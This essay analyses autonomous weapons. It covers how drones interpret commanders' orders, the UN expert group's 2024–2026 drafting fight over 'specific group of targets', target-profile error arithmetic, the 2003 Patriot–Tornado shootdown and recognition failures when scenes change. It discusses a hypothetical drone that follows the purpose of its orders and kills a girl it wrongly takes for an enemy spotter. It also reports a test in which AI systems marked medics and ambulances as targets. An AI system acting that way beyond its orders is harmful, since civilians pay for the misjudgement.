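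Hepworth and colleagues are also more optimistic than Robert Bunker, whose 2020 assessment gave a mixed "yes and no" on whether machines could manage shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. They change all four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They rely on recent advances in AI, which are real, and on their rescue story, which is invented and so is no evidence that a real vehicle would behave well.

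The threat of prison helps to deter a lieutenant from shooting prisoners. Prison cannot deter a machine, but a machine also has no desire for revenge, so the loss of deterrence may not matter much. The loss of a second responsible person matters more. When a lieutenant interprets a broad order badly, the commander answers for the order and the lieutenant for the interpretation. In a 2023 statement, the UK Government said that accountability "cannot be transferred to a machine". If so, either nobody answers for the machine's interpretation, or the commander has to answer for a decision that someone else would normally have made.

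Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use. That is true, but it does not settle which person in the chain should answer for a target none of them foresaw. Devitt's directive handles this better because the commander has signed a list of permitted actions, although the signature establishes less about who should answer when the order is looser.

A lieutenant can also ask questions and refuse orders. Machines can already be designed to request instructions, as the rescue vehicle does, but a machine must first detect that an order is unclear. It also needs a communications link, and the case for commanding by intent is strongest without one. Much of the questioning can happen before departure, when the rescue vehicle repeats its mission and limits back to the commander. A machine might also refuse an unlawful order, but a lieutenant can hold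 back even when the order is lawful, as Orwell did.

### When the order and its purpose come apart

Suppose a brigade must cross a bridge, and its commander fears a missile attack. The commander could order a drone to "attack any launcher you find in this valley before noon", or tell it to "keep the bridge safe until the brigade is across" and let it identify the threats. The two orders lead to different results in several situations.

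| What the drone finds | Under the literal order | If it follows the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher on a ridge just outside the valley, preparing to fire at the bridge | It does nothing | It attacks and saves the bridge |
| A wrecked launcher beside an occupied farmhouse | It attacks, because the shape still matches | It holds fire |
| A working launcher at eleven o'clock, after the brigade has crossed early | It attacks | It holds fire, though the commander may still have wanted the launcher destroyed |
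| A girl herding goats who is watching the bridge and talking into a radio | It does nothing | It may attack her as an enemy spotter |

Giving the drone more latitude clearly serves the commander better in the first two situations, provided the drone assesses them correctly. The third is uncertain because the commander's stated purpose was incomplete. People often have several aims and mention only the one that seems urgent.

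The girl comes from a true story by Paul Scharre, retold in Devitt's *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). A little girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team in Afghanistan and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, although an autonomous weapon might legally have done so. A drone that killed the girl by the bridge would be following its commander's stated purpose of protecting the brigade, but it would have missed something the commander had taken for granted. The narrower order would have spared her simply because she is not a launcher.

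A commander could reduce this danger by letting the drone use the purpose only as a reason not to attack. The drone could spare the wrecked launcher, but it could not add the girl to its targets or leave the valley. Devitt discusses a similar case, in which a projectile aborts its attack because a child has walked into the target building. Under Moyes's rules for target profiles, the commander still could not count on the drone's restraint when judging whether the attack was lawful. The restriction also has a military disadvantage, since the drone would have to ignore the launcher on the ridge while that launcher fired at the bridge.

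## Where does a chosen group of targets end and a class begin?

The four views disagree about how specific an order must be. States also disagree about which weapons any rule would cover, partly because whether a weapon selects its own targets can depend on the order it is given. A government that dislikes a rule on autonomous weapons may therefore be able to avoid it, without opposing it, by describing a class of targets as a group that its own officers chose.

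### The American definition

The Pentagon's directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. These weapons are meant to engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. They include homing missiles that lock on after launch, provided crews use tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on.

Mark Gubrud, a physicist and critic of autonomous weapons, objected in 2015 that a military could send out a weapon to search for its target under this definition. Suppose a crew selects a frigate on yesterday's satellite picture and launches a missile to find it. The frigate has moved, and there are now nine ships in the area. The missile can pass as semi-autonomous because a human selected the frigate, but it has to identify that frigate among the nine ships. If it picks the wrong one, it will sink a ship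 that nobody selected.

The difficulty is finding the selected target again, which gets harder the longer the weapon searches. A missile that arrives within three minutes will probably find the frigate close to where the crew expected it, but a drone that searches for a day may meet a different set of ships. The directive's examples of target groups, such as a formation of tanks, do not help with this problem.

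### Two years of drafts

The UN expert group in Geneva has been trying to find wording that all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can accept. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. He first presented it at the group's second session of 2024, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that In den Bosch revised the opening section during the September session, and that states discussed further wording from the ICRC on the last day.

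That opening section describes the weapons that the text covers. The table shows how it changed on the question of human choice.

| Version | Which weapons it covered |
|---|---|
| Early drafts | Weapons that identify *or* select a target, and engage it, without human intervention |
| December 2025 | Weapons that identify, select *and* engage a target; they stay covered even if a human set the target's parameters |
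| March 2026 | The Chair suggests an exemption for cases where the people behind the attack choose the "specific target or targets" |
| 5 June 2026 | The exemption now extends to a "specific target or group of targets" |
| 11 August 2026 | The Chair suggests "specific target or specific group of targets" |
| 31 August 2026 | The Chair suggests that people must also determine "the moment of engagement" |
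| 4 September 2026 | The Chair records what "specific group of targets" means, and the group adopts its report that evening |

The GGE on LAWS expert group's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) made it hardest to claim that a human had chosen the target. Under its sub-paragraph 1A, a weapon remained autonomous even if a human operator had set the parameters of the target. Without such a clause, a state could argue that a human selected the target by loading a description of a tank into a drone. Hardly any weapon would then count as autonomous, since humans have written the target profiles of all the weapons in use.

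The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of automatic transcripts with no official standing, records states' views on the later changes. Norway said on 31 August that it had made a big concession when identification became an additional requirement, which it could accept because of 1A. The exemption then removed part of what 1A had added. Norway called the June version "a marked step back". It would have preferred to cover even weapons with a human-chosen target if they could search for a long time or over a wide area.

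### What "identify" and "select" mean

The December text defines neither "identify" nor "select". In ordinary use, a weapon identifies an object when it determines what the object is, and selects it when it designates that object as the one to strike. A simple weapon does both at once, because an object that matches the target profile becomes the target.

States also disagreed about whether the text should include "identify", which the drafters dropped and later restored. The wording matters because a weapon may select targets without identifying them, or identify them without selecting. Suppose an analyst marks six vehicles in drone footage as launchers and lets the drone decide which of them to attack. The analyst has identified the targets, and the drone selects among them. A text covering weapons that identify *or* select targets would include this drone, but a state could argue that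 a text covering weapons that identify *and* select them would not. The same argument could exclude some landmines, if one accepts Sari's view of how mines work.

South Africa wanted to go further and describe these weapons as able to "positively identify" a target, which it thought would add certainty and help with accountability. Norway agreed that a weapon should be able to do this but did not want it in the description. A weapon too crude to identify anything reliably would then fall outside the text, although it gives more cause for concern than an accurate one. Norway was right, because a requirement that weapons ought to meet belongs in the rules, not in the definition that determines which weapons the rules cover.

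### "Specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets"?

By the final session, the relevant passage was paragraph 25A. Its first sentence covers a weapon even if a human designs, programs or otherwise determines a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Its second sentence exempts a weapon when the people who plan, approve or conduct the attack choose the "specific target or group of targets" themselves.

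The ICRC had warned in its August working paper (2026) that states must not weaken the paragraph or reduce its scope. At the meeting, it explained that someone could read "group of targets" in the second sentence as a category, such as tanks in general. On that reading, the text would not cover a weapon whose commander had chosen the category, even though the weapon itself chose which tank to destroy. The ICRC wanted to move In den Bosch's extra "specific", which was meant to prevent this reading, so that the phrase became "group of specific targets".

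Pakistan said the extra word might not be enough, because armies usually determine groups of targets by their characteristics. If such a group counts as specific, the second sentence cancels the first, and the text covers very little. Switzerland gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over an extended period. Brazil, Austria, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh also supported the ICRC's wording, and Norway did at first.

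In den Bosch refused, arguing that if every member of the group had to be a specific target, the word "group" would be superfluous because the text could refer to specific targets. Japan and South Korea agreed. They are right about the language, but the two wordings also differ in substance. The Chair's wording allows for a group whose members nobody has singled out, which the ICRC's wording arguably does not. An example is a column of tanks that a crew can see through dust but cannot count.

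The discussion confused even its participants. Russia rejected the phrase "group of specific targets" because it thought a whole group could then count as one target, with no need to acquire each member. Critics of the Chair's wording had much the same fear about that wording. Later that morning, Brazil listed Russia among the states on its side.

Mexico proposed a simpler solution: exempt only a "specific target or targets" and drop the reference to groups. Pakistan had already asked to return to the March wording, which did the same. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, Austria and Switzerland came to support this idea, and In den Bosch named it as one of two remaining options.

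By the next morning Norway had accepted the Chair's phrase, after what it called extensive talks in the break. It gave its understanding in three examples, which appear in the United Nations transcript for 1 September:

- An enemy vehicle with a particular number plate is a specific target, so the exemption applies.
- "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group, because its members are together in space and time, even if nobody has picked out each tank.
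- Enemy combatants A, B and C, in different parts of the battlefield, are not a specific group, so the weapon stays covered.

The third example is odd. Two weapons, one sent after A and the other after B, would be exempt, but a single weapon sent after both would not, even though a human has chosen exactly who may be struck in each case. Mexico's wording would treat all these orders alike. Norway's reading does at least give a clear reason for exempting the convoy, since anyone who can see it can tell which tanks belong to it.

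In den Bosch settled most of the question on 4 September, before the group adopted its report. He recorded in a formal meeting that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, and gave as an example "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If the system determines which objects to engage within a category or class, the exemption does not apply. This is close to what Pakistan had asked him to put on record. The United Nations transcript shows no objection. Turkey was the only state to speak, and it said that it would not discuss paragraph 25.

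The explanation in the Chair's speech makes the loosest reading of the phrase hard to defend. But it carries less weight than wording in the paragraph would, because a government that prefers a looser reading can say it agreed only to the text.

### Three orders

Three orders to the same drone illustrate the difference. The last column shows what the result would be if states had adopted the ICRC's wording.

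| Order | American definition | UN text, as the Chair explained it | "Group of specific targets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Attack Convoy Seven, now on the river road" | Semi-autonomous | Exempt | Exempt if people have picked out each vehicle |
| "Attack the armoured vehicles in this valley" | Depends on what the planner has seen | Depends on what the planner has seen | Covered unless people have picked out each vehicle |
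| "Attack any tank in this district" | Autonomous | Covered | Covered |

The convoy is the easiest case for an exemption. Officers have found a particular formation, and they can check its cargo and destination before they order the attack. The case becomes complicated only if the convoy changes, for example if it splits at a junction or a civilian bus joins the back of it to follow the only open road.

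An order to attack "the armoured vehicles in this valley" could specify either a chosen group or a class. An officer who has just watched nine vehicles park beside a river, and means those nine, has chosen a group. If the officer has seen none and only expects some to be somewhere in the valley, the same words describe a class limited to that area.

A useful test, which neither text contains, is whether the drone may attack a tenth vehicle that drives into the valley after the order. If it may, the order covers whatever fits the description, and the officer has not chosen a group. If it may not, the order covers only the nine vehicles already there, and the drone needs some way to tell the tenth from the rest, such as continuous tracking. A weapon that can recognise only "armoured vehicle" cannot carry out the narrower order unless something else keeps other vehicles away.

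Applying the test requires knowing what the officer meant and what the drone can do. A foreign government that sees nine burnt-out vehicles in a valley cannot tell whether anyone had watched them beforehand. The attacking state could say afterwards that it had determined the group, and only its own targeting records would show whether this was true.

"Any tank in this district" counts as a class under every reading except the one the ICRC feared. Pakistan described this kind of order, which covers a category of objects across a wide area for a long period, as the typical case the talks were meant to address. If the exemption covered such orders, the text would leave out the weapons that prompted the talks.

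### When will the weapon strike?

Even if everyone agrees on what the group is, the order may not determine when the weapon will strike. Brazil raised the problem of a loitering munition that a crew directs at one specific target and that then searches for hours or days, much like Gubrud's hunting weapon. Brazil understood the exemption to be for fire-and-forget missiles, which work for a relatively short time, so the crew still has a fair idea of the circumstances. The exemption would also cover the loitering munition, although by the time it strikes, the crew may know no more about the surroundings than if the weapon had chosen the target itself. Brazil wanted the exemption to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement.

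In den Bosch proposed adding the words "and the moment of engagement". Turkey objected that this turned one test into two, so that a loitering munition whose target a human had chosen would become an autonomous weapon merely because it picked its own moment to fire. Pakistan read the words the same way but called them the most important improvement in the draft. Nigeria worried that they would broaden the exemption, but a second condition narrows it, as Turkey and Pakistan understood.

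Few states liked the word "moment". Singapore pointed out that the targets of missiles and torpedoes move, so nobody launching one can fix the exact moment of impact. China noted that passively activated weapons have existed since the First World War. Bangladesh worried instead that a commander might meet the condition by naming a long period and letting the weapon select any moment within it.

Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement", which Brazil and many others preferred. The United States suggested "the timing of the attack". Singapore then proposed that people need only "take into account the anticipated circumstances", because nobody can determine the weather or what an enemy will do. Brazil replied that this would defeat the purpose, which was to stop the exemption from applying just because someone had named a target, even if the circumstances of the attack were completely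 unknown.

Israel made the best case against any condition on timing. It argued that what matters is who determines the target, and that people have made the critical judgement once they have determined it. This argument is persuasive for a warship on an empty sea, but much less so for a launcher beside a farmhouse.

India, Singapore and Japan pointed out that the text dealt with duration and area later, among the measures states should take. But those measures are for lethal autonomous weapons, so if the exemption removes a drone from that category, the limits on how long it may search no longer apply to it. New Zealand saw this problem and asked for an understanding that exempt weapons would remain subject to any otherwise relevant safeguards. When In den Bosch recorded the group's understandings on 4 September, he explained "specific group of targets" but did not mention timing.

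### Why states care about the label

As Pakistan put it, the paragraph only determines which weapons are subject to the prohibitions and rules elsewhere in the text, and the legal consequences come from those provisions. Under the December version, states were supposed to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. They were also supposed to prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a human, and to ensure that they could deactivate it in time or that it would disable itself. An exempt weapon would still be subject to the ordinary laws of war, as France and In den Bosch stressed, but not to these additional measures.

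In August, In den Bosch suggested removing the explicit limit on the number of strikes, partly because the text already referred to the scale of the operation. Turkey supported him, arguing that nobody could sensibly fix such a number in advance when several platforms attack together. Stop Killer Robots replied that a weapon able to carry out unlimited strikes seemed neither lawful nor acceptable.

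States also wanted to exempt weapons they regard as ordinary. Czechia was concerned about missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. China wanted to delete the first sentence of 25A because it might cover missiles that humans still control. Turkey described the exemption as "dear to our heart". Norway thought including such weapons would do no harm, since they raise no particular concerns about human control and later rules could take account of this. That is reasonable if the later rules turn out well, but a government that doesn't yet know those rules has good reason to want its weapons excluded from the start.

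Some states also tried to narrow the text according to a weapon's intended purpose. China wanted it to cover only weapons designed primarily to kill people, which would have left out a drone built to destroy tanks, however freely it chose among them. In den Bosch replied that the German 88-millimetre gun was built to shoot down aircraft but proved extremely effective against tanks. On 4 September he recorded that the group had considered proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function and had not adopted them, so the test is still what the system "is capable of" doing.

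The UN text differs from the American definition, which depends on what a weapon is intended to engage. The UN text covers a drone that can hunt for tanks because of its abilities, but exempts it whenever people choose its specific target. The same drone could therefore be covered on one mission and exempt on the next, depending on its orders. That is workable for rules about use, but rules about testing and legal review have to apply before anyone has given an order, so they make sense only if reviewers go by the drone's abilities and ignore the exemption.

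### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's report to the treaty's Review Conference recommended that states endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria said in September that several states had forced important deletions at the last minute, but it wanted to use what remained as the basis for negotiating a treaty. It argued that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the outstanding issues. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. Turkey had also stated on the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

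By the middle of the conference, a clear majority of 98 states supported a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year. An all-night session ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) lists both Russia and the United States among the reluctant states that have the technology.

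Because the conference decides by consensus, the majority had to accept a weaker mandate. The expert group will keep drafting an instrument until 2028. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) that whether the instrument will be legally binding depends on what the group recommends. The group also works by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also block a recommendation to make the instrument binding.

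The meaning of "group" may come up again in those talks. Paragraph 25 allows states to change the description later and include or exclude particular types of weapon. Several governments that disliked the exemption, among them Norway and Pakistan, said this was one reason they could accept the paragraph for now.

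## Does the weapon strike what the description means?

Everyone involved may agree that an order covers "any launcher in this district" and still be wrong about what the weapon will hit, because the weapon strikes whatever matches its target profile, whether or not it is a launcher. The order controls the strikes only to the extent that the profile corresponds to what the order means.

### How a concept becomes a pattern

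*Target profiles and labels*, a podcast episode from Article 36 (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), describes two translations between the human concept of a target and the strike. Before anyone uses the weapon, designers turn the concept into a pattern of data, called a profile. During the attack, the weapon's processor compares live sensor readings with that profile. Either step can lose some of the meaning. Designers who want to hit tanks might build the profile around engine heat, but buses have hot engines too. A tank that has stood under trees all night with its engine off may no longer match the profile.

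Engine heat is a proxy feature, something a sensor can measure that stands in for what the human means. Which proxies a weapon can use depends on its sensor. A mine with a pressure plate can use only weight, while a missile-defence radar can combine an object's radar signature with its speed and direction. Better sensors allow a more precise description of the target, but they do not directly measure whether a vehicle belongs to the enemy.

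In his 2019 paper for Article 36, Moyes draws the result as two overlapping circles. One contains the things the human wants to strike, and the other the things that match the profile. The weapon does what its user wants when it strikes something in the overlap. It may also strike things that match the profile but that nobody wanted to hit, and it will not strike wanted targets that do not match.

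Landmines are the simplest case. The 150-kilogram profile of an anti-vehicle mine is narrower than the 10-kilogram profile of an anti-personnel mine and falls entirely within it. It excludes most people on foot, but a tractor fits it just as an armoured car does. The thresholds of real mines vary. In the podcast, Moyes put them at 5 or 10 kilograms for anti-personnel mines and perhaps 30 to 50 or more for anti-vehicle mines, which makes the two profiles more alike. Governments have argued about this boundary because they worried that sensitive fuzes, and devices that set off a mine when someone disturbs it, could make an anti-vehicle mine behave too much like an anti-personnel one.

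At the other extreme, a torpedo might carry the acoustic signature of one particular enemy ship, which few other objects would match. But the torpedo can miss that ship if it sounds different, perhaps because of a damaged propeller. A weapon with a cruder profile misses its target less often but hits more things that nobody meant to attack. Moyes adds that the gap matters more the longer a weapon operates, because it encounters more objects that could match by mistake.

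### How many strikes go wrong?

Whether a weapon strikes only the intended targets depends heavily on what else is in the area. Suppose a district holds 20 enemy launchers and 400 civilian lorries, and a commander orders a group of drones to attack any launcher there. The drones examine each vehicle once and carry enough munitions to strike every vehicle they identify as a launcher.

A loose profile matches 90% of launchers and 2% of lorries, so the drones hit 18 launchers and 8 lorries, and 31% of the 26 strikes are wrong. The share is this high, despite a false-match rate of only 2%, because there are 20 lorries for every launcher. A tighter profile might match 70% of launchers and 0.2% of lorries. The drones would then hit 14 launchers and, on average, 0.8 of a lorry, so about 5% of strikes would be wrong.

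The commander could also keep the loose profile and choose a smaller area. If that area contains the same 20 launchers but only 10 lorries, the drones hit an average of 18 launchers and 0.2 lorries, so about 1% of strikes hit a lorry.

| Profile and limits | Launchers hit | Launchers missed | Lorries hit | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, 400 lorries | 18 | 2 | 8 | 31% |
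| Tight, 400 lorries | 14 | 6 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Loose, smaller area with 10 lorries | 18 | 2 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Loose, 400 lorries, at most 5 strikes | 3.5 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 31% |

In general, suppose there are *L* launchers and *C* lorries, and the profile matches a share *h* of the launchers and a share *f* of the lorries. The share of strikes that hit lorries is then

*fC* / (*hL* + *fC*).

Engineers can influence *h* and *f* when they build the profile, while the commander influences *L* and *C* by choosing where and when to use it. Limiting the area can therefore substitute for precision. If the number of lorries falls from 400 to about 51, about 5% of the loose profile's strikes are wrong, which matches the tight profile, and it still hits four more launchers. Moyes likewise notes that a weapon's chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the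 area.

A smaller area does not always reduce the share of strikes that are wrong, however. If the commander halves the district and this halves both the launchers and the lorries, the drones make half as many mistakes, but 31% of their strikes are still wrong. The share falls only if the commander knows enough to exclude lorries and keep launchers. In the worst case, the district has no launchers, perhaps because they left overnight, but the loose profile still matches eight lorries and every strike is wrong.

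A cap on strikes, by contrast, limits the number of wrong strikes without helping the drones tell a lorry from a launcher. If the drones may strike only five times and meet the 18 matching launchers and 8 matching lorries in random order, they will hit about 1.5 lorries on average instead of 8, though the share of wrong strikes stays at 31%. The cap also forces a pause, when someone can examine the results before allowing more strikes. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the first five strikes hits a lorry, so that person has a good chance of discovering the problem.

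Averages understate the value of that pause, because mistakes may come in clusters. The 2% of lorries that match might all be one model, a fuel tanker with a long cylinder on its back. A district whose fuel company owns forty of them would then suffer far more than eight wrong strikes, and drones that share software would all make the same mistake.

However, the tight profile leaves six launchers intact, four more than the loose one, and those four may later be used to kill people. Whether to accept that risk depends on how the launchers are about to be used and on whether the army has another way to stop them. A crew defending itself against an incoming missile may die if its weapon misses even one target, so designers of defensive weapons have a strong reason to keep profiles loose.

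### The Patriot missile and the Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the battery operators' screen showed it coming straight at them.

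The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including no reply to an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and reflected the threat known to exist in Iraq.

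The worked example helps explain why a broad target profile was so dangerous there. Coalition aircraft were flying in and out of Kuwait, so even a small chance of mistaking each one for a missile could add up. A profile limited to missiles that Iraq might fire would have given up little protection, if the intelligence about Iraq's weapons was right.

The board listed the criteria among eight contributory factors, which also included the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the routing of aircraft. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had several causes, including the "wide classification criteria". According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), however, US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and concluded that the crew that fired had followed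 existing procedures. The British and American accounts are compatible, because working identification equipment would have prevented the attack and narrower criteria might have too.

The Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon, since its crew decided to fire. (The board's list also includes "autonomous" operation, but this meant that the battery was working without its own data link to headquarters.) But the crew did little to check that the object matching the profile was the intended target. They had about a minute to act and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Requiring an object to match for longer is therefore another way to narrow a profile, though a crew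 that believes a missile is coming may not feel able to wait.

### "Do not strike if an ambulance is near"

The Tornado matched partly because of the missing reply. In effect, the Patriot's instructions were to attack anything that flew like a missile unless it identified itself as a friend. Supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes suggest a similar exception for civilians, such as holding fire when the weapon detects an ambulance.

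This exception is also a profile. Article 36 writes it as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z". Engineers have to translate "ambulance" into sensor data, as they did with "launcher", and decide what counts as near. The weapon can then make the same two kinds of mistake. Many sorts of vehicle serve as ambulances, and dust, darkness or the angle of view may hide their markings, so the weapon may fire because it has not recognised one. It may also mistake a white van for an ambulance and not fire at a launcher. A commander who wants to predict the weapon's behaviour must understand two imperfect profiles and how they interact.

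Moyes warned that the exception also shifts a burden onto civilians, whose protection comes to depend on displaying the right signal. Unlike an ambulance crew, who can paint a large red cross on the roof, a farmer driving a wounded neighbour to hospital in a pickup truck has no such sign to display. Moyes also fears that the emblem would be respected less if people learned that it stopped weapons from firing. Soldiers would have a reason to put it on their own vehicles, which would give the enemy a reason to ignore it.

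An exclusion profile can even put more ambulances at risk, if it makes commanders less careful. Suppose that a commander without a profile would send drones only into an area with two ambulances. With a profile that recognises 80% of ambulances, the same commander accepts an area with twenty. The drones will fail to recognise about four of them, twice as many as would have been at risk without the profile. Moyes's rule against relying on such a profile would prevent this.

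A recent test gives some reason to doubt that such recognition is reliable. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that researchers at the American company Vals AI found that leading AI systems marked civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as targets. In one comparison, the researchers gave 14 systems an AI-generated image with two prompts, one describing a realistic scene with wounded people and medics and the other presenting the picture as coming from a computer game. This is evidence that capable general image recognition does not guarantee respect for protected people, but the systems were marking an artificial image rather than operating a weapon, and the comparison does not show how often a drone would make the same mistake.

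### Recognition outside the conditions of training

The worked example treats the match rates as fixed, but engineers measure them in particular places, with particular vehicles, sensors and weather. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting said that every autonomous weapon has a model of the environment in which it can work and becomes unpredictable outside that environment. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 suggest how large the effect can be.

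#### Radar images and the ground behind the vehicle

Some of the best evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar, which produces images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. Modern networks identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of the images. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder collection, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The best network scored 96.4% when the training and test images came from similar conditions. Networks trained on simple scenes and tested on cluttered ones scored between 12.9% and 33.6%.

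To look for the reason, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central square containing the vehicle in MSTAR images and trained a standard network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still named the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so it had learned something about the ground where the Americans happened to photograph each vehicle.

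Shaya then repeated the test on the newer collection, training on sandstone and bare soil and testing on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would be right about 2.5% of the time.

| What the network could see | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

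Hiding the background made the network more accurate on new terrain, so the background had been causing errors. The network had been using it as a proxy for the target, though no designer chose that proxy. A designer who picks engine heat as a proxy for a tank knows about the choice and can check what else is hot. But a network that partly relies on the soil can pass every test at the site where engineers collected its training data, and its users may discover this reliance only when they send it somewhere else.

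A network that engineers first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better. It relied on the background slightly more than a network first trained on photographs, and it scored 16.8% on the new scenes. Shaya warns against ranking the two networks by their results on those scenes, because the earlier benchmark ranked them in the opposite order.

The angle of view also affects accuracy. Shaya trained networks with the same number of images but varied the radar's downward angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the test angle differed from the nearest training angle by 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained only on views of vehicles from within one 60-degree wedge scored between 14.9% and 29.0% on views from the other sides. Changing the radar frequency reduced accuracy much less, and their best network still scored 89.2%.

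Shaya's most worrying result for targeting concerns gaps in the training data. In one test, the network had been trained on images of 30 types of vehicle at the test angle, but on images of the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised those ten types 9.0% of the time and misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30, apparently because it had learned to associate the test angle with those 30. When the training data had included no vehicles from the test angle, its recognition rate was 22.4%.

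An army is likely to have the same kind of gap in its training data. It might collect images of enemy launchers from every angle but have few of the local milk tankers. If the effect carries over, the system could classify a tanker seen from an unusual angle as a launcher, and nothing in the result would reveal the gap. As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests that the system, which has the angle of each image, measure how far that angle is from those in its training data and refer doubtful cases to an analyst. A drone without a radio link can't consult an analyst. It could hold fire in doubtful cases, but it would then miss more targets.

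These figures are not error rates for weapons. Naming one of 40 vehicle types is much harder than telling a launcher from a lorry, and many of the mistakes, such as confusing two models of car, would be harmless in practice. Shaya used only a few networks and relatively small training sets for the tests of angle. How far the scores fell is better evidence than the final scores, because the same networks did very well until the scene changed.

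#### Cameras, camouflage and small targets

Many drones use ordinary cameras, and an enemy can change what those cameras see. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They used mean average precision, which scores a detector out of 100 on how well it finds, outlines and correctly names vehicles. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles but 56.8 on vehicles under branches, netting or special camouflage covers. Branches lowered the score most, to 54.1.

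Stein and colleagues recovered some of the loss by using image-editing software to paint artificial camouflage onto the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9. Even adding crude black bars to the pictures raised it to 62.6, because the detector learned to recognize partly hidden vehicles. Engineers can therefore prepare for a change they expect without collecting real examples of it, but this helps less with a trick that nobody has thought of.

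The test had only 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles, mostly close-up views from the ground in which the vehicle was easy to find. The main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. Some of those distinctions matter a great deal, since the test included both the Russian T-90 tank and the American M1A2.

Vehicles look smaller from the air and are harder to find. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, who came from European research institutes and defence firms, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of video from military sites in France and Norway. No public detector could have seen this footage in training. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles. The best reached an average precision of 29.3%, where a detection counted as correct if its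 box sufficiently overlapped the true one. On a stricter measure, no detector exceeded 10% for small objects seen from the air.

Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved results on aerial views. One detector's score rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, but the same training lowered its score on ground-level views from 26.9% to 18.9%. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need training data from the military setting.

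The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Some detectors found a tank but left its gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter to an operator. A military that trained its own detector would also expect to do better than these public ones, and the test did not include large vision-language models. The test is therefore good evidence against putting a downloaded detector on a drone, but weak evidence about the best system an army could build.

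Infrared cameras help at night but do not remove the problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes how infrared drone images differ substantially, both within and between collections, because of factors such as location, altitude, weather and sensor type. These differences make it hard for a system that detects vehicles in one setting to detect them in another.

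#### The missing number

None of these tests measures *f*, the share of civilian objects that would match a military target profile. The newer radar collection contains only civilian vehicles, and the networks had to label each one from a fixed list. Stein and colleagues used pictures of military vehicles. Liezenga and colleagues merged military and civilian vehicles into one class, so confusing a tank with a van did not lower a detector's score.

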